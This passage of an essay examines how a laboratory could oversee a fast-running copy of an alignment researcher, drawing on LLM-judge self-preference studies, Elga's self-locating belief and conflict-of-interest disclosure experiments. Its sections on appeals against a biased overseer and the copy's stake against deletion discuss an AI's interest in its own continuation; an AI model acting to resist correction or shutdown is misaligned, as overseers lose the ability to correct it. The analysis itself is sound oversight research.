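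A third explanation is that the question is too hard for the judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four earlier studies in which models had preferred their own worse answers to better ones. They then replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge chose that answer just as often, it was not favouring itself. On one reading-comprehension test, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers about a 34% chance of being the better ones, but rated other models' inferior answers even higher. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after this correction. Some self-preference survived, including in the larger Qwen models.

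An original who can no longer follow the copy's mathematics would probably accept a wrong proof from anyone, so if she approves one from the copy, loyalty or a shared belief may not be the reason.

The newest results conflict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, measures the difference between each judge's preferences and human verdicts, then subtracts the same difference for six unrelated judges. Most judges still favoured their own model or its relatives. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines which models chose which models' text in earlier work on "AI–AI bias" and reports no detectable preference for a model's own text. On that account, models favour model-written text in general. If alignment researchers share tastes in the same way, an outsider from the field may have much the same tastes as the original, and adding more such outsiders would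 help less than the calculation with 84 flaws suggests.

Pombal and colleagues also tried a panel of five models from different developers on a simpler task, checking whether answers had followed instructions such as "no commas". A majority vote reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, though some bias remained. The improvement came mostly from including good judges and less from mixing developers. A laboratory choosing outside reviewers should therefore probably put ability before independence, although it needs both.

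These models also differ from an original reviewing its copy. They had no stake in the verdict, and they judged their own answers or those of closely related models, whereas the copy has ten months of experience that the original lacks. No experiment has tested a reviewer who both shares the author's mind and competes with the author, and such a test would be needed to learn how an original would behave.

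### Reviewing at one-tenth of the speed

So far the original has had time to read everything. Suppose the copy spends the same share of its life working as she does, so that it does 400 hours of research during her 40-hour week. The share of its work that she can check is

share checked = t ÷ (s × c)

where t is the fraction of her working time that she spends on checking, s is the copy's speed compared with hers, and c is how long it takes to check an hour's work. If she gives half her week to it and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, she can cover 0.5 ÷ (10 × 0.2), or 25%. If the flaws are spread evenly, she finds seven or eight of the hundred instead of thirty. At a thousand times human speed, she would cover a quarter of one percent. The laboratory can hire more outsiders to read the rest, but there is only one original.

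The original has to rely on the copy's summaries for everything she doesn't read. This is a problem even if the copy is honest. A summary includes what its author thinks is important, such as the broad assumptions, and leaves out the details, where the slips are. The original is good at finding slips, but she shares most of the copy's assumptions and can't see the flaws in the ones she shares. She would do better to read a random quarter of the full work, provided that someone other than the copy chooses the pages.

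If she falls behind and reads each piece of work a week after the copy finishes it, the copy may have spent ten weeks building on a mistake before she finds it. The laboratory will then be reluctant to acknowledge the mistake, and so will she if she approved the earlier steps.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the wider problem in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by checking its equations or by finding out who wrote it and how. Most people who trust such a textbook have only done the second. Carlsmith argues that evidence about the process matters more as outputs become harder to check, and that people already use it with human colleagues, since they often have good reason to think those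 colleagues are honestly trying to do good research.

Carlsmith applies this to an AI system trained to imitate a leading researcher called Bob. If people could trust the system to act as Bob would, even when they could not check its answers, they would quickly have an automated researcher at Bob's level. He considers it an open question whether such training would work.

If the copy is faithful, the original seems very well qualified to describe how it does research, but her knowledge of it dates from day 0, and she would also be vouching for herself. If the laboratory asks whether the copy is careful about evidence that contradicts its theories, she will probably answer based on whether she thinks she is careful about such evidence herself, and most people think they are.

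How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging work they can test by experiment or check by formal methods. If the copy claims that its method detects deception in a certain model, a technician who knows neither of them can rerun the method. If the copy has written a proof that software can verify, the original's opinion adds little. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as an argument that a safety strategy covers all the important risks. People can only think about such an argument and discuss it, and experts go on disagreeing. The laboratory would most want the original's judgement on this kind of research, but shared beliefs would also do the most damage here, because no failed experiment would correct them.

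### What does the copy owe an overseer it thinks is biased?

Suppose the original rejects the result for the third time, and the copy concludes that she is protecting her published argument about monitoring. The copy may well be right, but a copy that had gone badly wrong would also think its overseer was unreasonable. The laboratory could not tell which was the case from how strongly the copy felt.

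Someone who thinks a judge is biased can ask for a different judge or appeal against the ruling, but usually has to obey it in the meantime. By analogy, the copy should stop when the original tells it to, keep giving her complete and accurate records, and take its complaint openly to someone else at the laboratory. It may say that she is biased and explain why, but it should not act as if its complaint had already been upheld.

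An appeal by the copy is fair only if someone other than the original hears it and can overrule her. The wait could also be a burden. For a copy running at ten times human speed with nothing useful to do, a four-week appeal would last 40 weeks, though it would not experience the wait if the laboratory paused it and saved its latest state. If the original's report could get the copy deleted, the laboratory would be asking the copy to cooperate with a biased judge in a case about its life. Few people would do that willingly, so the laboratory shouldn't base an irreversible decision on her report alone.

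The copy also has duties when the bias favours it. If the original approves a paper and the copy then notices a gap, it should report the gap. If she asks it to keep an error quiet to protect their name, it has no duty to obey, because her authority as overseer comes from the laboratory and does not extend to deceiving the laboratory. The laboratory would learn more about the copy from whether it reports errors that nobody else has found than from its complaints about harsh reviews.

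In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth expects that his original would be "strongly rooting" for the more capable emulation. An overseer who badly wants the emulation to succeed is likely to make the same mistakes as the lenient original.

### Should the copy oversee the original in turn?

If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the copy could review a week of the original's writing in 8 of its own 400 working hours. If the copy is right about the monitoring argument, it has also given up some mistaken beliefs they shared, so it might find flaws in her work that she could not find in its work. Her reviews are the part of her work most worth checking. The copy could quickly show which of the rival's 50 objections to sound passages were mistaken, and an outsider could confirm this.

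The original and the copy might each go easy on the other in return for the same treatment. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which six research groups at Johns Hopkins University solved problems and reviewed one another's solutions. In the version where authors knew who had reviewed them, every solution a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept that player's next one by about 2%, so reviewers gained by being agreeable. Review still worked fairly well across the six groups, since 78% of the solutions that reviewers accepted were correct, compared with 62% of all submitted solutions. The study also found that cooperation between referees and authors made review more accurate.

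This is a reason to let the original and the copy work through each other's drafts together. But the players were solving problems that had right answers, so their helpfulness could improve a solution, and they dealt with several colleagues instead of depending on one. With a conceptual argument, the laboratory might not be able to tell whether the two had corrected each other or merely agreed to stop arguing.

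The copy can also review the original's work without having the power to stop it. If the copy has drifted in a dangerous direction, the original may be the first to notice, and a copy that could halt her work or remove her as overseer could suppress her warning. The laboratory could let the copy comment on everything she writes, including her reviews of its research, and have an outsider who depends on neither of them decide how to respond to the comments.

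## Can an agreement made before copying remove the conflict?

On the morning of day 0 there is still only one researcher. She has reason to treat both of her successors well, since each will remember being her. The laboratory could therefore ask her to settle the disputes in advance by signing terms covering credit for research, names and the copy's continued existence, which both successors would have to keep.

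### What would she sign?

Of the two research plans described earlier, X gives the better result and most of the credit to the copy, while Y gives most of the credit to the original. With b = 5 and k = 0, the original scores X at 11 and Y at 13, and the copy scores them at 14 and 10. If the researcher gives both successors equal weight before the copying, she averages their scores:

X: (11 + 14) ÷ 2 = 12.5

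Y: (13 + 10) ÷ 2 = 11.5

Before she is copied, the researcher signs an agreement to X. After the copying, the original prefers Y to X by 13 to 11, so the agreement has to bind her even though she now wants to get out of it.

The laboratory can learn little about her character from her signature. If she counts both successors equally, she expects half the credit under either plan, so credit adds 2.5 to both scores and doesn't affect her choice. She would still sign for X if b were 50. An ambitious researcher would therefore sign the same document as a selfless one, and the laboratory would discover the difference only afterwards.

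Her choice does depend on how much weight she gives the copy. If that weight is w, and the original gets the rest, her score for X exceeds her score for Y by

1 − 0.6 × b × (1 − 2w)

| Weight given to the copy | Plan X | Plan Y | What she signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 13 | Y |
| 1/3 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 1/2 | 12.5 | 11.5 | X |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | X |

A researcher who expects to wake up only as the original, perhaps because she holds the biological view of identity, gives no weight to the copy's interests and prefers Y from the start. The conflict then exists before the copying, and nobody represents the copy when the agreement is made.

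*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), describes a similar choice, in which someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. For simplicity, Hanson assumes that the original keeps everything only one of them can have, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy starts from scratch. If the lawyer is indifferent to having a copy around, she might agree as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could even begin in debt for its own hardware, if it could earn enough to repay the loan.

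This is a much lower standard than equal weight. A copy might be glad to exist under plan Y, or under far worse terms, so a researcher who followed Hanson's lawyer could keep everything for the original and truthfully say that the copy would accept the deal. The laboratory should therefore ask which standard she used. It could also appoint someone to negotiate for the copy, but that person would have to guess what the copy will want.

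### Could she be unsure which one she is?

A researcher might weigh her successors equally because she cares about both, or because she feels uncertain about her own future. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth says he feels sentimental about his original when he thinks of himself as "not knowing which I will become". Uncertainty would be more useful to the laboratory than affection, because even an egoist would want fair terms if she might become either party.

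The best-known argument for such uncertainty is in the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. His enemies, who never lie, send him a message saying that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with experiences identical to his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

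Elga defends the equal odds with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and the two wake up in states that neither could tell apart. The researchers have also tossed a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the copying. The argument has three premises:

1. When Al wakes up, he should think there is a 10% chance that the coin landed heads.
2. If he learned that he was Al, he should still say 10%, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
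3. He should also say 10% if he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second premise implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each of the heads cases. Al should think he has an even chance of being the duplicate.

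Elga admits that the third premise is controversial. To support it, he supposes that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, although he knew the night before that this was unlikely and has learned nothing about the coin since.

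Other philosophers reject the principle. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles of this kind usually confuse risk (knowing that the odds are even, for example) with uncertainty (having no idea of the odds), and that they tend to lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only while neither the copy nor the original can tell which of the two it is. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, Hanson says that people would have to convince a new emulation that it was the emulation, because it would remember being human a moment earlier. Once it is convinced, the principle no longer applies. The copy in our example knows what it is, and the original knows that she still has a body, so neither has any reason to protect the other as a possible self. The researcher is not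 uncertain before the copying either, because she knows who and where she is.

The laboratory could try to create the uncertainty on purpose. With the researcher's consent, the two successors would wake up in plain rooms that looked identical, one real and one simulated, each with the agreement on a table. The simulation would have to be realistic enough, down to the feel of the pen, that neither could tell which room she was in. An egoist who accepted Elga's argument would then sign for X, because she would expect a score of 12.5 instead of 11.5. But once the original walked out of the real room, she would know who she was and would prefer Y again.

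Equal weight also leads to odd results when there are many copies. If the laboratory plans to make fifty, the original gets one fifty-first of the weight, and the researcher might sign terms that ruin her only successor with a human body. In a related case from Elga, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by building hundreds of brains in the same state as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. His enemies could then build thousands, and he could build millions. Elga writes that he is uncomfortable with the idea that the Earth's fate could depend on such a "brain race".

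*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes a similar problem in ethics rather than belief. Six people are about to share a pie when one of them announces that doctors will split her into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right that those hundred people already share her body, and if people should always maximize total welfare, the other five should give her their slices. The paper treats this result as unacceptable. A researcher could similarly demand more for her successors by planning to have more of them, so the laboratory should settle the number of copies before it negotiates anything else.

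### Does a promise bind both successors?

An agreement is of little use if one successor can say she never made it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". On his view, if only the original is the researcher, the copy remembers signing but has promised nothing. If neither successor is the researcher, nobody has to keep the promise, and a debtor could escape her debts by having herself copied.

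*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* raises the question of what happens to personal debts after a split but does not answer it. Two of the theories it describes suggest possible answers. On Lewis's theory, both successors were already present before the copying, so both signed the agreement. David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West think that what counts as the same person depends partly on convention, including which past actions people accept responsibility for and how their society passes on property. If a society always held both successors to earlier promises, this practice would help make each of them the person who had promised. The researcher could accept the practice in writing before the copying, although one contract falls far short of a social convention.

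There may also be reasons, independent of identity, to hold both the researcher and the copy to the agreement. The laboratory relied on her signature when it paid for the copying, and the copy would not exist if she hadn't signed. The second reason is weak by itself, because a promise that parents make in order to have a child doesn't bind the child. But the copy, unlike a child, remembers reading the terms and choosing them. It would also be inconsistent for the copy to claim the researcher's publications as its own while rejecting her signature.

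Philosophers debating advance directives disagreed about whether an earlier self can overrule a later one. A promise to someone else is different because it gives that person a claim to have it kept. People can release themselves from a promise made only to themselves, such as a resolution to give up smoking. The researcher should therefore make her promise to the laboratory and state that each successor can hold the other to it. If she made it only to the laboratory, managers could release whichever successor they found more useful.

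It is also unclear how much each successor would owe. If the researcher borrowed $100,000 before the copying, the lender should not get $200,000 back. Hanson suggests that lenders could lend to a family of copies as a whole, or refuse to lend to anyone with a copy who had deliberately defaulted. He also mentions holding all copies responsible for what any of them does, using fines as punishment where possible and insurance to spread the cost. Shared responsibility would work badly for research conduct, because an original who had to pay for the copy's misconduct would have a reason to hide it.

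Some terms should not bind the copy even if the researcher signed them sincerely. If she agreed on day 0 that the laboratory could delete the copy, she was accepting a risk for someone who could not yet object. Ordinary terms also become harsher when the copy runs faster than the original. A copy running at ten times her speed would experience a five-year agreement as fifty years, so the limits on the copy should depend on how much time it has experienced.

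### Making the agreement worth keeping

Even if both successors are morally bound, the original scores two points less under X than under Y, while the copy scores four points more. If the copy gave the original something worth three points to each of them, both would be better off than under Y, and neither would need much virtue to keep an agreement on these terms.

They shouldn't make the payment in credit. The original would need more than 60% of the credit to prefer X, since 10 + 5 × 0.6 = 13, and the copy would still do better than under Y. But the copy's work earned it 80%, so the authorship record would be false, and colleagues rely on that record to judge who can do what. Money or a guaranteed job would be better, and the laboratory would probably have to provide it, because the copy may own nothing.

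The laboratory could also punish breaches, but only those it discovers. If breaking the agreement gains the original two points and she has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed eight points to deter her. The laboratory would easily notice if she refused to work on plan X, but it would have much more trouble proving that she had supported X in public while writing unfairly harsh reviews of every step.

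An agreement made before copying works best for dividing things outsiders can observe, such as money, jobs and names. It could also require the original to review the copy's work honestly, but the laboratory couldn't check whether she had done so without another reviewer. The agreement also couldn't settle a dispute over whether the monitoring argument is sound.

### Would it help to disclose the conflict?

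The easiest measure is to have the original state her interest at the top of every report, so that managers can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment which suggests that such disclosure could make her reports worse.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The team recruited 147 students and asked some of them to estimate the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, the advisers, could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The team paid estimators for accuracy, one group of advisers for the accuracy of the estimators' answers, and two other groups of advisers for how far those answers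 exceeded the true value. In one of these last two groups, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
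| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators trusted the suggestions less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their individual answers were further from the truth. Their average answer with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration cancelled out students' tendency to guess low. Estimators also earned less with disclosure, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

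The team suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the team called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in later studies and reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that each can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

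The result held for house prices as well as jars of coins. In a follow-up with 261 people, advisers suggested prices for four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds, and those who had to disclose their interest copied out the warning by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

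In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using simulated advice at the levels the original advisers had given. He measured how far people's answers were from the private estimates of well-informed advisers who had no reason to exaggerate. The average gap was $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with undisclosed biased advice and $6.49 with disclosed biased advice. Because Robertson set the advice himself, his study confirms how recipients react but doesn't test whether disclosure makes advisers more biased.

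Robertson concludes that disclosure may help when the adviser knows little more than the recipient, but do harm when she knows much more, as the original does when managers ask her about the copy's mathematics. He also found that disclosure can hurt people when the adviser has a conflict but her advice isn't biased, because they discount good advice. Managers could therefore ignore an honest original's accurate warning about the copy because she declared her interest as required.

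Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure works. They argue that it has worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. The original will probably believe her own report, so disclosure may work less well for her. But she also has more reason to protect her reputation than students who gave anonymous advice for a few dollars.

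The laboratory still needs to know about her interests, because it can use the information to decide which questions to stop asking her, as well as to discount her reports by some unknown amount.

### Names, recusal and blind review

Nobody has tried the remaining measures (separate names, recusal and arbitration) on a person and her copy. The case for them rests on how people use them now.

The agreement could address disputes over credit and reputation by letting both successors list everything the researcher published before day 0 and requiring them to publish later work under different names. It could also require her to deposit her notebooks, drafts and unfinished ideas with someone outside the laboratory on day 0. This would provide a dated record to check if the original later claimed to have had an idea before the copying. The main drawbacks are that these steps would take the researcher's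 time and that the copy would lose the reputation attached to its old name. The record would also miss ideas that she couldn't yet put into words, which are the ones both successors are most likely to claim. Accurate credit wouldn't stop the original from preferring plan Y, because it would leave her with 20% of the credit for plan X.

Recusal means that the original takes no part in decisions in which she has a stake. It is most valuable when the laboratory is deciding whether to keep the copy running, because a mistake could be irreversible. But she has some stake in almost everything the copy does, so a strict rule would prevent the laboratory from using her knowledge. She could also influence a decision without attending the meeting, because those making it will want her opinion of the copy. It would be better for her to answer specific factual questions in writing, such as whether a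 certain proof repeats a mistake she used to make. She would give no overall recommendation and, where possible, wouldn't know which decision depended on her answer. The copy should follow the same rule for decisions about the original.

Blind review lets the original judge a paper without knowing whether the copy wrote it. This keeps her rivalry with the copy, and her wish to protect their shared name, from affecting her judgement. The laboratory would need comparable papers by other researchers to mix with the copy's, and an editor to remove obvious signs of authorship. Even then, she might recognise her own way of thinking within a page. After each review, the laboratory could ask her to guess who wrote the paper. If half the papers were the copy's and she guessed right 80% of the time, the blinding would have failed for most of them. Blind review also doesn't correct for beliefs that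 she and the copy share, and it can't help with deciding whether to switch the copy off.

### Outside judges

Robertson's results support outside validators more than disclosure alone. He found that access to an unbiased adviser improved people's estimates more than anything else, and that disclosing a conflict helped when such an adviser was also available. However, people were bad at judging when they needed unbiased advice, so he recommends making second opinions compulsory or subsidising them. The pre-copy agreement could require an outside opinion on every important decision. If it left managers to ask for one when they felt unsure, they might not ask after reading a confident report from the original.

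Outsiders can help with any dispute that depends on judgement, including whether the copy is faithful and whether its result is right. But they are expensive, and they would need access to confidential research and perhaps to the researcher's private memories. They may defer to her because she is famous, or share the mistaken beliefs of her field. If the laboratory picks and pays them, they may favour the outcome it wants, which will often be approval. The researcher could choose them herself before the copying, when she doesn't yet have to take either successor's side.

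She could choose an arbitrator in the same way, for disputes about what the agreement means. An arbitrator could divide an unfinished project, decide who may use the old name, or set the payment that makes plan X acceptable to the original. This would work well for questions of division, which need a final answer more than a perfect one, but badly for scientific questions. The laboratory also owns the hardware and could ignore a ruling in the copy's favour, so the agreement would need to give the arbitrator some control. For example, another organisation could store the copy's latest state so that the laboratory could not destroy the only version.

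### Choosing whom to copy

All these measures are meant to limit how the original acts on her preference for plan Y. A researcher who cared little enough about credit would not have that preference, so she would keep the agreement without any payment or penalty. Caring less about credit reduces disputes over credit and reputation, and it makes the original a better reviewer. It would not resolve a dispute over the copy's existence, because a researcher who doesn't care about fame can still want to live.

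This would leave the laboratory with fewer people to choose from. It would also need a test that an ambitious person couldn't easily pass, so it couldn't rely on asking candidates whether they would sign for plan X. A candidate's past conduct is better evidence, such as whether she gave students first authorship when they had earned it, or dropped her own project when a rival's was more promising.

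The laboratory could also end up selecting researchers who give way too easily. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would work for the lowest wages and be most likely to repay their loans. He also expects selection to favour emulations that regard being shut down as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. A laboratory that picked whoever accepted its terms most readily would attract similar people. They would cause fewer disputes, but a researcher who gives way easily to her employer may be less likely to report that its safety plan is unsound.

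Hanson's advice to would-be emulations includes the question "Can you get along with people like yourself?" The researcher can't know the answer on day 0, since she has never met a copy of herself. Her indifference to credit may also not last in the copy. She may have cared little about credit because she had plenty, but the copy would start a new career under an unfamiliar name.
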